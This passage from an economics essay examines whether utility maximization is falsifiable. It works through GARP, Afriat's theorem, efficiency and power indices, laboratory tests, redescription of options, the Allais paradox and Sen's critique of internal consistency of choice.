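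This also casts doubt on Boland's claim that the hypothesis is metaphysical and not a tautology. If the defender may use any description, he can assign a utility of 1 to whatever a person does on each occasion and 0 to everything else. Such a function exists for any behaviour we can imagine, so we can no longer conceive of someone who maximizes nothing. The hypothesis could still be false if "maximize" described what goes on in people's minds. Perhaps Hugo buys sandwiches out of habit and never compares them. Boland thought that surveys were suspect and that observing how people decide was difficult or impossible. But if that is why we can't refute the hypothesis, the obstacle is a lack of evidence about minds, not the words "every" and "there is".

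Boland thought the only substantive question was whether economists would say what it would take to convince them that maximization had failed. An economist who lists the options before Greta chooses, and promises not to revise the list, has done so. Boland doubted that many would, and expected them to tell critics to build a model without maximization and see whether it fitted the data better. That is a reasonable challenge, but neither side can use it to test "everyone maximizes something", because they would first have to agree on what counts as the same cup before comparing a rule like Ben's with a ranking of cups.

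## What purchases at given prices can rule out

Economists who test demand theory on purchases usually decide what counts as the same option before they look at the choices, though Boland doubted they would. Like Samuelson, they treat a bundle as the same option at every price and date, so each budget determines which bundles the shopper can choose from. With options defined this way, the theory rules out many purchases, and economists can say exactly which.

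### Two purchases that fit no utility function

On Monday a coffee costs £1 and a croissant costs £2, and Iris buys one coffee and two croissants. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two coffees and one croissant. She spends £5 each day, and on either day the other day's bundle would have cost £4, so her purchases conflict in the same way as Dora's.

Suppose Iris has an increasing utility function, so that more of one good and no less of the other always gives a higher number. On Monday she could have bought (2, 1) and spent the spare pound on another coffee. She chose (1, 2) instead, so she ranks it at least as high as (3, 1), and therefore above (2, 1). On Tuesday she could have bought (1, 2) and another croissant, so by the same reasoning she ranks (2, 1) above (1, 2). No function can rank each bundle above the other.

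GARP extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Let pₜ be the prices on occasion t, xₜ the bundle the shopper buys, and pₜ·x the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Define two relations:

xₜ R x if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x

xₜ P x if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·x

x R y means that the shopper bought x when she could have afforded y, and x P y means that she could have afforded y with money to spare. GARP holds if no chain of purchases x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ ends with xₖ P x₁. Iris's purchases violate GARP with a chain of two links, the shortest possible, and Felix's violate it with a chain of three.

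We need to assume that utility is increasing. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function fits any purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. We avoided this problem with the café's cups by banning ties. For purchases, it is enough to assume that the shopper always wants a little more of something.

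### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker had shown that demand satisfying his strong axiom comes from a utility function, but his proof required the shopper's purchases at every possible price. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem requires only a finite list of purchases. If the list satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else its buyer could have afforded. Concave means, roughly, that further units never add more utility than earlier ones did. If the list violates GARP, no increasing utility function ranks the purchases this way.

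The theorem also gives a test by arithmetic. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when we can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra pound on that occasion. Under the inequality, xₛ can be better than xₜ by at most the utility of the extra money xₛ would have cost.

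Each time Iris made a purchase, the other bundle would have cost £1 less than the one she bought, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Jonas faces the same prices and buys (3, 1) on Monday and (1, 3) on Tuesday. Each day he spends £5, and the other bundle would have cost £7. The inequalities hold with both us equal to 0 and both λs equal to 1. Afriat's method then produces a utility function by taking, for each bundle, the smallest value that any of the purchases allows. With c coffees and r croissants, this is

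U(c, r) = the smaller of c + 2r − 5 and 2c + r − 5.

Both of Jonas's purchases have a utility of 0. Any bundle he could have afforded on Monday has c + 2r ≤ 5, so its utility is at most 0, and the same holds for Tuesday with the other expression. The same construction works for any purchases that satisfy the inequalities. The harder part of the proof is showing that GARP guarantees the numbers exist, which Dziewulski and colleagues do in full.

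The theorem also shows that any purchases at fixed prices that fit an increasing utility function also fit a continuous and concave one, so such purchases can never refute continuity or concavity on their own. Samuelson had asked why anyone should believe that indifference curves have their assumed shape. Purchases at fixed prices cannot count against that shape unless they are inconsistent with utility maximization altogether. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) note in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that the shape becomes testable when budgets are not linear, for instance because of bulk discounts.

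GARP also does not restrict when people buy. A shopper who buys a little when everything is cheap and a lot when everything is expensive can satisfy GARP, although she could have saved money by doing the reverse. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), which applies GARP to people's daily purchases, gives such an example.

### How badly a shopper fails

GARP sorts shoppers into those who pass and those who fail, but some failures are worse than others. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure now called the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). We shrink every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent and count a bundle as affordable only if it fits the smaller budget:

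xₜ R x if e pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x

with a strict inequality for P. The smaller e is, the fewer comparisons remain and the easier GARP is to satisfy. The CCEI is the highest value of e at which the purchases pass (strictly the supremum, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines it).

Iris's shrunken budget is 5e, and the bundle she didn't buy costs 4. She could afford it with money to spare whenever e is above 0.8. At 0.8 it costs exactly her budget, so R holds in both directions, P holds in neither, and GARP is satisfied. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8, meaning that some increasing utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as anything costing up to 80% of what she spent. The CCEI is 0.875 for Dora, 0.75 for Felix and 1 for Jonas.

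The index can understate the inconsistency in a long chain, because breaking one link breaks the whole chain. In each of the three weeks, Felix spent £4 when he could have bought another of his bundles for £3. If the alternative had cost £3.96 in one of those weeks, his index would rise to 0.99, even with the other two weeks unchanged. Partly for such reasons, economists have devised other measures, and *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) lists several. The money pump index adds up what a trader could gain by exploiting the whole cycle, which for Iris is £2 out of the £10 she spent. The Houtman–Maks index depends on how many purchases we must discard before the rest pass.

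### Passing without being tested

A shopper can satisfy GARP simply because the budgets make a violation impossible. Suppose Iris has £5 on Monday and £10 on Tuesday, and prices don't change. If she spends all her money each day, she could have afforded Monday's bundle on Tuesday but not Tuesday's bundle on Monday, so nothing she buys can violate GARP. Sippel, whose experiment is described below, noted that household data often look like this, since relative prices change little from year to year while incomes rise. Hal Varian's 1982 finding that total American consumption since the war satisfied GARP was therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seemed.

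In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a GARP test by how often a shopper who picked at random from each budget line would violate GARP.

Iris's two budget lines cross at 5/3 of each good. One third of Monday's line lies inside Tuesday's budget, and only a purchase there could conflict with a later one. If Monday's purchase falls there, GARP forbids the third of Tuesday's line that lies inside Monday's budget. A random shopper therefore fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or one time in nine. Since most random shoppers would pass, Iris's failure is informative, but Jonas's success is very weak evidence that he maximizes anything.

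Changing the prices would not help much. With two goods and two budgets, the shares of the two budget lines that lie inside the other budget can't add up to more than one, so random shoppers fail less than a quarter of the time. Experimenters need more budgets to get a powerful test. Accepting small violations also reduces power. If we pass anyone with a CCEI of at least 0.9, the share of random shoppers who fail Iris's test drops from one in nine to about one in fourteen.

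Reinhard Selten combined the pass rate and the power of a test in his index of predictive success, which is

(share of subjects who satisfy the theory) − (share of possible outcomes that satisfy it).

If everybody passed Iris's test, the index would be 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If everybody passed the test with three cups of coffee, it would be 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. When the budgets never cross, the theory allows every outcome, so everybody passes and the index is 0. The index would always be 0 for a tautology, because a tautology would fit every possible outcome.

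### What people do in the laboratory

Several economists had tested the axioms on household surveys and found inconsistent purchases. Sippel (1994), in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, explained why those results were largely inconclusive. Households stock up on some goods and report their purchases inaccurately, and their tastes may change between purchases. In a more controlled experiment in 1973, experimenters changed the prices each week in a psychiatric hospital's shop, where 38 patients spent tokens they had earned by working. Half of the patients bought inconsistently, but the experimenters thought counting errors could explain all but two cases, and some patients could also shop elsewhere.

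Sippel's design was close to the form we imagined Felix filling in at one sitting. Each subject spent an hour alone in a laboratory and could consume only what they had chosen from the experimenter's eight goods, which included video clips, magazines, coffee and sweets. Subjects chose a bundle for each of ten budgets, knowing that they would receive the bundle they had chosen for one budget drawn at random. The prices differed enough for many of the budgets to cross. In one version of the experiment, two budgets differed only in that prices and income were 15% higher in one of them, which tested Samuelson's prediction that changing both by the same proportion leaves purchases the same.

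Most subjects violated the axioms, according to the published version of the study (Sippel, 1997). Changes of taste are an unlikely explanation, because the subjects made all ten choices almost at once. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a utility maximizer can also violate GARP if goods come only in whole units, since the money left over may not buy anything. Sippel had anticipated this and chose finely divisible goods. A better objection is that GARP assumes people always want more of something, but someone may not want any more cola or magazines within an hour. Sippel's artificial currency had no other use, so a subject who had enough of everything had little reason to spend the rest carefully.

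Experiments with money avoid this difficulty. Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv (2014) asked 154 people to divide each of 50 budgets among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three possible states, and subjects knew only that two of the states together had a probability of 2/3. *GARP-EFM* (2026) applied the GARP test to each person's 50 choices and found that only 20 people (13%) passed.

The test is demanding because fifty budgets make 1,225 pairs, and one careless choice can create a violation with any of the others. A random shopper would almost certainly fail, so Selten's index, which subtracts the random pass rate from the actual one, is about 0.13. That is low, but a survey whose budgets never cross scores zero even though everyone passes. The choices of 87% of the subjects contradicted the theory, which is evidence against both the claim that everyone exactly maximizes a stable utility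 function and the claim that the theory is a tautology.

The theory may still help predict what people buy. *GARP-EFM* trains a forecasting model on invented shoppers who all satisfy GARP, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that such training substantially improves predictions of real consumers' choices. Researchers have also begun testing language models for GARP, although some early tests used only two goods and few budgets.

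### When unobserved preferences still allow a test

GARP replaces a search through infinitely many utility functions with a check on a finite list of purchases. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, ask when such a replacement is possible. Their question covers any theory that claims observations fit something unobserved, such as a preference. Mongin had shown that one such claim is refutable, and they wanted a general condition.

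They imagine that we could observe the hidden preference directly. If the theory would then consist only of "for all" statements, it is equivalent to a list of "for all" statements about what we can actually observe. For example, if we could see a shopper's ranking, the theory would be that for all x and y she ranks one at least as high as the other, that for all x, y and z her ranking is transitive, and that her ranking agrees with all her observed choices. None of these statements claims that something exists, so there must be a test that uses only her choices, and the strong axiom is one.

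A theory about unobserved pairings shows how this can fail. Suppose someone claims that every man in an infinite universe is paired with exactly one woman, but we can't see the pairs. Even if we could see them, the theory would contain the statement "for every man there is a woman". The claim would be false if there were infinitely many of both but one infinity was larger than the other (as there are more real numbers than whole numbers), and no finite set of observations could reveal that.

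Chambers and colleagues also want the test to be "effective", meaning that a computer program could list everything the theory forbids. They imagine a theory that rules out certain lengths of "love cycle", a chain of people in which each person loves only the next and the last loves only the first. If no program can list the forbidden lengths, someone might find a cycle of a forbidden length and have no way to prove that the theory forbids it. Economic theories rarely have this problem. The theorem gives an effective test for theories of individual choice, group choice and equilibrium in games.

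They conclude, as Mongin had, that Boland was wrong to infer from the words "there is" that rational choice is unfalsifiable. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the test excludes anything. The claim "Some ranking, with ties allowed, puts each purchase at least as high as its alternatives" also meets the condition, yet its list of forbidden observations is empty because, as we have seen, total indifference fits every purchase.

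### Preferences that depend on prices

The list is also empty if we let a shopper's preferences depend on the budget she faces. Iris's two purchases, which fit no increasing function of coffee and croissants, then become easy to explain. On Monday she maximizes

c^0.2 × r^0.8

and on Tuesday she maximizes

c^0.8 × r^0.2.

Anyone who maximizes a Cobb-Douglas utility function whose exponents sum to one spends a share of the budget on each good equal to its exponent. On Monday Iris spent £1 of her £5 on coffee and £4 on croissants, and on Tuesday she did the reverse. We could explain this by saying that she prefers whichever good is more expensive, so her exponents change with prices. If exponents can change with prices and budget, we can fit any shopper who never faces the same prices and budget twice, including one who picks at random, by setting the exponents to match what the shopper spent.

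Bilancini (2010), in *On the Rationalizability of Observed Consumers' Choices*, proves the general result for preferences that may depend on anything observable, such as the weather or other people's purchases. A choice then shows a preference only between bundles under the same circumstances, since the shopper can choose the bundle but not the circumstances. If the budget is one of the circumstances, purchases from different budgets never conflict, and complete, transitive and increasing preferences fit every finite set of purchases in which people spend their whole budgets. This result is a special case of what happens when an economist may redescribe options freely.

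Bilancini also proves the converse, that if the circumstances affecting tastes do not include the budget, the theory rules out some purchases, even when the list of circumstances is infinite. For example, if Iris's tastes depend on the weather, her purchases on two rainy days at certain prices could still refute the theory.

Bilancini considers people who care about what everyone else buys. Their purchases could contradict revealed-preference theory only if prices changed and everyone else still bought exactly the same bundles, which hardly ever happens. He infers that economists who assume price-dependent preferences must add restrictions that rational choice alone does not supply. Frank and Nagler (2013) replied that economists should not avoid assuming such preferences, and recommended a more pragmatic approach that takes account of weaknesses in revealed-preference theory.

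Buyers of goods like designer handbags can care about the price itself. But an economist can test that claim only if they also say how price matters. If the claim is that buyers want a handbag more when its price is higher, a price cut that raised the number sold would count against it unless something else had changed. If price may matter in any way at all, the theory would fit whether the number sold rose or fell.

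## Why redescribing the options makes every choice consistent

Ben, Greta and Iris all made choices that fit no ordering of cups or bundles. In each case, an economist could find an ordering that fits by adding something to the description of what they chose, such as the position of the cup, the cup beside it or that day's prices. A single redescription can replace all these additions, and it works for every choice function on every list of options.

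### The proof

A choice function c picks one option, c(A), from each menu A. For any such function, we can replace each option x on menu A with the pair (x, A), read as "x chosen from menu A". A small coffee that appears on three of the café's menus then becomes three options. Each menu A becomes a new menu of the pairs (x, A) for every x on A, and a person who took c(A) now takes (c(A), A).

Each redescribed option includes the menu it is on, so it can appear on only one menu. Someone can violate the weak axiom only by facing the same two options on two different menus, so no choices among the redescribed options can violate it.

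Suppose a person chooses c(A) from each menu A, and we redescribe each option x in A as the pair (x, A). We can order these pairs by assigning a utility of 1 to each pair (c(A), A) and 0 to all the others. Each redescribed menu then contains exactly one pair with a utility of 1, which is the one the person chooses. This works for every choice function because we assumed nothing about c.

The ordering does not help us predict choices. The café now has nine options, which we can rank without ties in 362,880 ways. Because the four new menus share no options, each of the 24 choice functions fits 15,120 of these rankings. Suppose we have watched Ana choose from all three pairs of cups and want to predict what she will take from the full menu. There are 45,360 rankings that still fit, and each cup is the top choice from the full menu in a third of them. Under the original description, only one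 ranking would be left, and it would put the medium first.

The theory still excludes one kind of behaviour. Someone who takes a small from the full menu on Monday and a large from the same menu on Tuesday has no choice function, so the proof doesn't cover them. Adding the date to each description removes this exclusion too, and economists have a precedent for this. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* quotes a standard graduate textbook as saying that, strictly, "bread today and tomorrow should be viewed as distinct commodities".

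Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescriptions like these save the axioms only trivially. The weak axiom holds for the pairs only because it never applies to them. They think a successful redescription should let us use the axiom to infer some of a person's choices from the others. Knowing that Ben takes "the medium from the full menu" doesn't tell us what he takes from any other menu, so the redescription is compatible with his choices but doesn't explain them.

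### When a cup counts as the same option

Writing the whole menu into each option is an extreme redescription. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general framework that also covers milder ones. For each option x, the theorist specifies when choosing x from menu A counts as the same as choosing x from menu B. The only formal requirement is that "counts as the same" is an equivalence relation, meaning that every choice counts as the same as itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if one choice matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. The groups of matching choices become the new options, and the theorist applies the usual consistency conditions to them.

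The standard theory treats x as the same option on every menu. If we instead treat x as a different option on each menu, the options become pairs (x, A), where A is the menu, and every choice function fits an ordering.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove that drawing more distinctions never turns consistent choices into inconsistent ones. If an ordering of the original options fits someone's choices, we can give each new option the rank of the old option it came from, and the resulting ordering still fits the choices. So each further distinction leaves the theory's empirical content unchanged or reduces it.

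For example, suppose we distinguish only between a cup chosen from a pair and a cup chosen from all three. A small coffee then counts as one option on both menus of two and as a different option on the full menu. The choices from pairs still have to fit a ranking of the three cups, which 6 of the 8 possible patterns do. Any choice from the full menu is allowed, because its options appear on no other menu. This allows 6 × 3 = 18 choice functions, compared with 6 in the standard theory and 24 when a cup counts as a different option on every menu. The twelve additional choice functions resemble Ben's, and the six still excluded are those in which the choices from pairs form a cycle.

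Ben's rule suggests a different distinction. For someone who always picks the middle option, Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose that an option counts as the same on two menus if and only if it is the middle one on both. With three cups, this allows all 24 choice functions, because a cup that is not in the middle becomes a new option on every menu. If we also count a cup as the same when it is in the middle of neither menu, the theory rules out some choice functions again. The table compares these rules, counting the smaller of two cups as the middle one.

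| A cup counts as the same option on two menus | Options | Choice functions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| always | 3 | 6 of 24 |
| if it is in the middle of both or of neither | 5 | 16 of 24 |
| if both menus have the same number of cups | 6 | 18 of 24 |
| only if it is in the middle of both | 7 | 24 of 24 |
| never | 9 | 24 of 24 |

The rule that allows 16 choice functions and the rule that allows 18 both permit Ben's choices, but they exclude different people. Someone who takes the medium over the large, but takes the large when a small is also available, violates the first rule and satisfies the second. Someone who takes small over medium, medium over large, and large over small violates the second but can satisfy the first. An economist therefore has to choose a rule before saying what the theory excludes, and the definition of an ordering gives no reason to choose one over another.

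### Beef stew on cold days

We could list the differences between the café's menus, but we have no such list for ordinary life. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that without one, we can't test whether anyone chooses consistently.

One example is a customer who, offered beef stew or rice salad, takes the stew on cold days and the salad on hot days. An observer who ignores the weather sees him choose differently from the same menu, so his choices don't even form a choice function. If the observer includes the weather in the description of each dish, so that "stew in cold weather" and "stew in hot weather" are different options, the customer is choosing from two separate menus, and an ordering easily fits his choices.

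Dasgupta and colleagues divide a test of the maximization hypothesis into four stages. The observer picks a person, identifies the options and menus that the person faces, watches some choices, and shows that no ordering fits them. Boland thought the difficulty lay in the last stage, but Dasgupta and colleagues place it in the second, because every dish has countless features and the customer's behaviour does not directly show which of them matter to him.

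An observer who finds a violation may have described the options as the customer sees them, in which case the customer is inconsistent. If the observer described them wrongly, the customer may be consistent or inconsistent under the right description. As with Ben's cups, the observer can't tell from the violation alone whether the description is wrong, the customer is inconsistent, or both.

For the same reason, choices can pass the test without being consistent. Suppose the café puts lids on medium and large cups but not on small ones, and Ana cares only about whether her cup has a lid. She takes the medium over the small and the small over the large. Her choices fit an ordering of the three cups, but they are inconsistent about lids, because she takes a lid the first time and refuses one the second.

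The article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking adds the difficulty that a person may find several options equally acceptable. Even if the customer has taken the stew a thousand times, he might have been equally happy with the salad, and might take it next time. An observer has to decide how many observations are enough to say that he strictly prefers the stew.

Dasgupta and colleagues infer that nobody can falsify the maximization hypothesis, but they deny that it is a tautology. Whether they are right to deny it depends on which of two claims they mean. The first is that a person's choices fit an ordering under some description of the options. We have just proved this, so no behaviour could contradict it. The second is that a person's choices fit an ordering of the options as that person sees them. This could be false, as it is for Ana if she cares only about lids. Dasgupta and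 colleagues mean the second claim when they speak of the "true" description, but an economist who makes a customer's choices consistent by searching for any description that works has shown only that the first claim holds.

### Whether a joint test can refute anything

The problem of testing two claims at once also arises outside economics. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. An astronomer who predicts the position of a planet relies on a theory of gravity and on assumptions about the telescope and about which other bodies are nearby. If the prediction fails, logic doesn't determine whether the theory or one of the assumptions is false.

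Dasgupta and colleagues end their argument by calling their problem one example of a general difficulty, and conclude that refutations by experience are never logically conclusive. This weakens their main claim. If "not falsifiable" means that no observation could conclusively refute a hypothesis, then the theory of gravity isn't falsifiable either, and there is no reason to single out utility theory. If it means that no observation could give us good reason to reject the hypothesis, the claim doesn't follow from the fact that each test also relies on other assumptions. Scientists often reject a hypothesis in such tests when they have better evidence for the other assumptions.

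The restaurant customer shows how we could get such evidence. Suppose we watch him choose between stew and salad at ten lunches, five on cold days and five on hot days. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records of his choices. If the options are just "stew" and "salad", two records fit an ordering, the one where he always takes stew and the one where he always takes salad. If the description includes the weather, four records fit. If it includes the date, all 1,024 fit.

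Adding the weather therefore removes very little of the theory's content. A customer who picked at random would fit the weather description only once in 256 times, so a record that fits it is good evidence that weather matters to him. The weather description also gives a prediction for the eleventh lunch, which the description by date does not. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the observer has no external logical ground for preferring one description to another. That may be true of logic, but the weather description rules out far more possible choices than the description by date, and the observer can use that difference to choose between them.

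The argument is much weaker if the economist chooses the feature after seeing the record. Ten lunches can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. Each division allows two records, besides the two in which the customer orders the same dish every day. An economist who can pick any division afterwards can therefore fit all 2 + 2 × 511 = 1,024 possible records. For example, the economist might claim that the customer takes the stew when the waiter wears a tie, or when the newspaper mentions Belgium. Later lunches could refute either claim, but they could not refute the practice of replacing each failed claim with another.

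Experimenters can make it harder to find a new feature that would make the choices consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues say that a conclusive test would require an observer to control every conceivable feature of the environment and to know that they had done so. Nobody can do that, but Sippel's laboratory design ruled out the weather, the season and most changes of taste as explanations. Anyone who claims that his subjects were consistent has to name another feature that changed between budgets and mattered to them.

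### What economists did about the Allais paradox

Decision theorists have had to choose between giving up the theory and redescribing the options. Under expected utility theory, people value a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices, with prizes in millions of francs, as a counterexample.

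| | One gamble | The other gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. No utility function allows this. Preferring the certain 100 means that

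u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Adding 0.89 u(0) to each side gives the expected utilities of the two gambles in the second choice, so the person must prefer the 11% chance of 100 there.

Redescribing the outcomes can remove the conflict. Someone who turns down a certain 100 and wins nothing will probably regret it, so we could call that outcome "nothing, with regret" and treat it as different from plain nothing. The two choices then involve different utilities, and both can be optimal. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this response in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that the theory becomes empty without limits on such reinterpretation. Baccelli and Mongin quote both remarks.

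Mongin (2019) reports that five studies between 1968 and 1979 put versions of the paradox to subjects. The proportion who violated the theory ranged from 27% to 61%, with most rates at the lower end. He concludes that after these replications the paradox had refuted expected utility theory as a description of behaviour, but notes that the experiments tested two of the theory's assumptions together. One is the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The other is the principle of compound lotteries, which treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. The experiments do not show which of the two is false.

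The principle of compound lotteries is a rule about when two descriptions refer to the same thing. Most decision theorists kept this principle and gave up independence. According to Mongin, they did so for a mixture of logical, intuitive and practical reasons, and the most influential may have been that keeping the principle makes the mathematics of alternative theories easier. A few researchers have questioned the principle instead.

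Economists could have protected expected utility theory by redescribing the prizes, but most who built alternatives kept the prizes as sums of money and changed the theory. This is good evidence against the suspicion that economists always rescue their theories by redescription. It is weaker evidence about how they treat ordinary utility theory, because they can give up the independence axiom and still assume that people have an ordering of gambles.

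### Payoffs and utility

Hodgson, who distinguishes maximizing payoffs from maximizing utility, would not accept this defence. By a payoff he means an explicit reward, usually money, whose expected worth both the players and the analyst know. He points to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who maximizes money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who maximizes money and expects this offers the smallest amount possible. In experiments across many cultures, players rarely reached this outcome.

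Defenders of utility theory can say that responders also care about fairness, honour or custom. Hodgson objects that defenders can always find some such motive. He quotes Samuelson's 1937 remark that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result" from assuming that people maximize utility. He writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is everything else about the situation. Even if f never changes, E always does, if only slightly. Two choices that seem to conflict therefore never involve exactly the same E, so they cannot show that f has changed or does not exist.

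This is the description by date in another notation. If f can respond to any difference in E, then f fits every record of the customer's ten lunches. But an economist can say which parts of E matter. Suppose the claim is that responders in the ultimatum game care only about how much money each player ends up with. This claim is much looser than payoff maximization, but a responder would contradict it by refusing £1 out of £10 from one proposer and accepting the same division from another, because no strict ordering of divisions fits both decisions. Hodgson's two versions of the theory leave out such intermediate claims, including Samuelson's own theory of the consumer.

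Hodgson's other example shows that a redescription can also have consequences. Someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Hodgson observes that a defender can break the cycle by saying that the two Zs were slightly different, perhaps in timing, so that the person preferred Y to Z₁ and Z₂ to X. That is correct, but transitivity now implies the ranking

Z₂ > X > Y > Z₁.

The person must therefore prefer Z₂ to Z₁, and the difference between them must matter more to her than the difference between X and Y. If Z is a cup of coffee, and the only difference is that she was offered Z₂ ten minutes later, the defender is claiming that a ten-minute delay matters more to her than the difference between the other two drinks. An experimenter could test this by letting her choose when to have her coffee and seeing whether she waits. The defender can avoid this test only by distinguishing options that nobody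 could offer together, such as "Z when the alternative is X" and "Z when the alternative is Y".

Hodgson is right that the results economists derive from utility maximization come partly from other assumptions. He criticizes Gary Becker on this point, since Becker applied the theory to topics such as marriage and the family and claimed that it yields testable predictions. Hodgson notes that his argument resembles Duhem and Quine's, but his main complaint is that a theory compatible with any behaviour cannot explain what caused a particular act.

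Hodgson also thinks that critics have wasted their efforts on the evidence. In the 1970s, development economists argued about whether peasants were rational. Critics gave examples of peasants who seemed not to be, and defenders could fit each example to some utility function. Hodgson advises critics in such debates to reply that we know in advance that any behaviour can fit the theory. The critics could also have asked the defenders to say, before the next harvest, which differences between one year's choices and another's they would count as relevant.

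## Sen's argument that consistency needs something outside choice

An economist needs some idea of what the peasants care about to say, before the next harvest, which differences between two choices matter. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued since the 1970s that economists need such ideas even to judge whether two choices are consistent.

Samuelson and Little had hoped to describe what consumers buy without using preference or utility. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, asked why we should expect one choice to agree with the next if there is no preference behind them.

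If Dora bought the March bundle because she liked it better, we have a reason to be surprised by her conflicting purchase in April. But if we refuse to say anything about what she likes, her March purchase gives us no reason to expect anything in particular in April. Sen concluded that economists found the weak axiom plausible because they were still thinking in terms of preference.

Little could answer that he expects consistency because he has seen it, as sailors expected the tides to repeat before anyone could explain them. That would be a good answer if he had the evidence, but hardly anyone had tested the axioms on individual shoppers when Samuelson and Little adopted them, and most of Sippel's subjects later violated them.

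### Why two choices cannot contradict each other

Twenty years later, Sen went further in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), calling the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He held that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something external to choice, such as objectives, values or norms.

Sen compared choices with statements. "Small is better than medium" and "medium is better than small" contradict each other, whoever says them. When Ben takes a small from one menu and a medium from another, he performs two acts, and acts are neither true nor false. We get a contradiction only if we also assume that Ben always takes the drink he thinks best, which is a claim about his aims.

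In *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, a French-language article on Sen's paper, Baccelli (2013) distinguishes "vertical" coherence, between a choice and the desires and beliefs that led to it, from "horizontal" coherence, among several choices. Revealed-preference theorists had described horizontal coherence so precisely that some of them wondered whether they still needed the vertical kind, but Sen thought they did.

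Sen (1996), in *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?*, answers yes to the title's question but grants that economists still have practical reasons to use the axioms. He objects only to defending or interpreting them without reference to anything outside choice. He also showed that some results hold without them. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one meets a short list of seemingly mild conditions. Sen's 1993 paper extends the theorem to social choices that need not satisfy any internal consistency condition.

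### Three sensible people who violate the axioms

Sen supported his thesis with examples of people who break contraction consistency and seem perfectly reasonable once we know why.

A guest at a party is offered a tray with one apple left on it. He wants the apple but thinks it rude to take the last one, so he takes nothing. If the tray had held a second apple, he would have taken the one he left.

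A woman has known a man for a few hours when he invites her for coffee, and she accepts rather than go home. He then adds that they could also smoke marijuana together. She now turns down both offers and goes home. (Bhattacharyya and colleagues tell the story this way. In the version that Baccelli quotes from Sen, the drink is tea and the drug is cocaine.)

The third example is older and comes from *Games and Decisions* (1957) by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A waiter offers a diner steak or fish, and the diner orders fish. When the waiter comes back to say that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, the diner changes his order to steak.

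| | Choice from the smaller menu | Choice from the larger menu |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | nothing, leaving the only apple | that apple, when there are two |
| Woman | coffee, rather than going home | going home, when marijuana is also on offer |
| Diner | fish, rather than steak | steak, when frog's legs and snails are also on offer |

All three break contraction consistency, because each takes something from the larger menu and leaves it on the smaller one, where it is still available. They also break the weak axiom. The diner chooses fish from one menu and steak from the other, though both menus offer both dishes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the examples violate even a weaker condition that allows for ties. Under this condition, a person who strictly chooses x over y from one menu may treat them as equals on a larger menu but may not strictly choose y over x there.

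### Caring about the menu and learning from it

The guest and the diner break the same axioms for different reasons. We cannot state the guest's rule without mentioning what else is on the tray, since "the last apple" means the one with no other apple beside it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this a menu-dependent criterion. The diner wants a well-cooked steak, which we can describe without mentioning frog's legs. He has noticed that only good restaurants serve frog's legs, so the longer menu gives him evidence about the steak, which is menu-dependent information. The woman's case is similar, because she cares what sort of man she has coffee with and learns something about him from his second offer.

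We can tell the two cases apart by giving the person the same information in another way. The diner will order steak from the original two-dish menu if a friend assures him that the chef is excellent, but the guest won't take the last apple even if someone assures him that it is delicious.

Luce and Raiffa also gave an example of a menu-dependent criterion, in which an arbitrator divides gains between two people. With invented numbers, suppose he can give them any amounts of utility that add up to 10. He gives each of them 5, which is 5 less than the most either could have had. Then the first person's maximum falls to 5. An equal split is still possible, but it would give the first person everything available to them and leave the second 5 short. To share the disappointment, the arbitrator gives the first person 2.5 and the second 7.5, which leaves both 2.5 short. He has now rejected the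 equal split that he chose from the larger set of possibilities.

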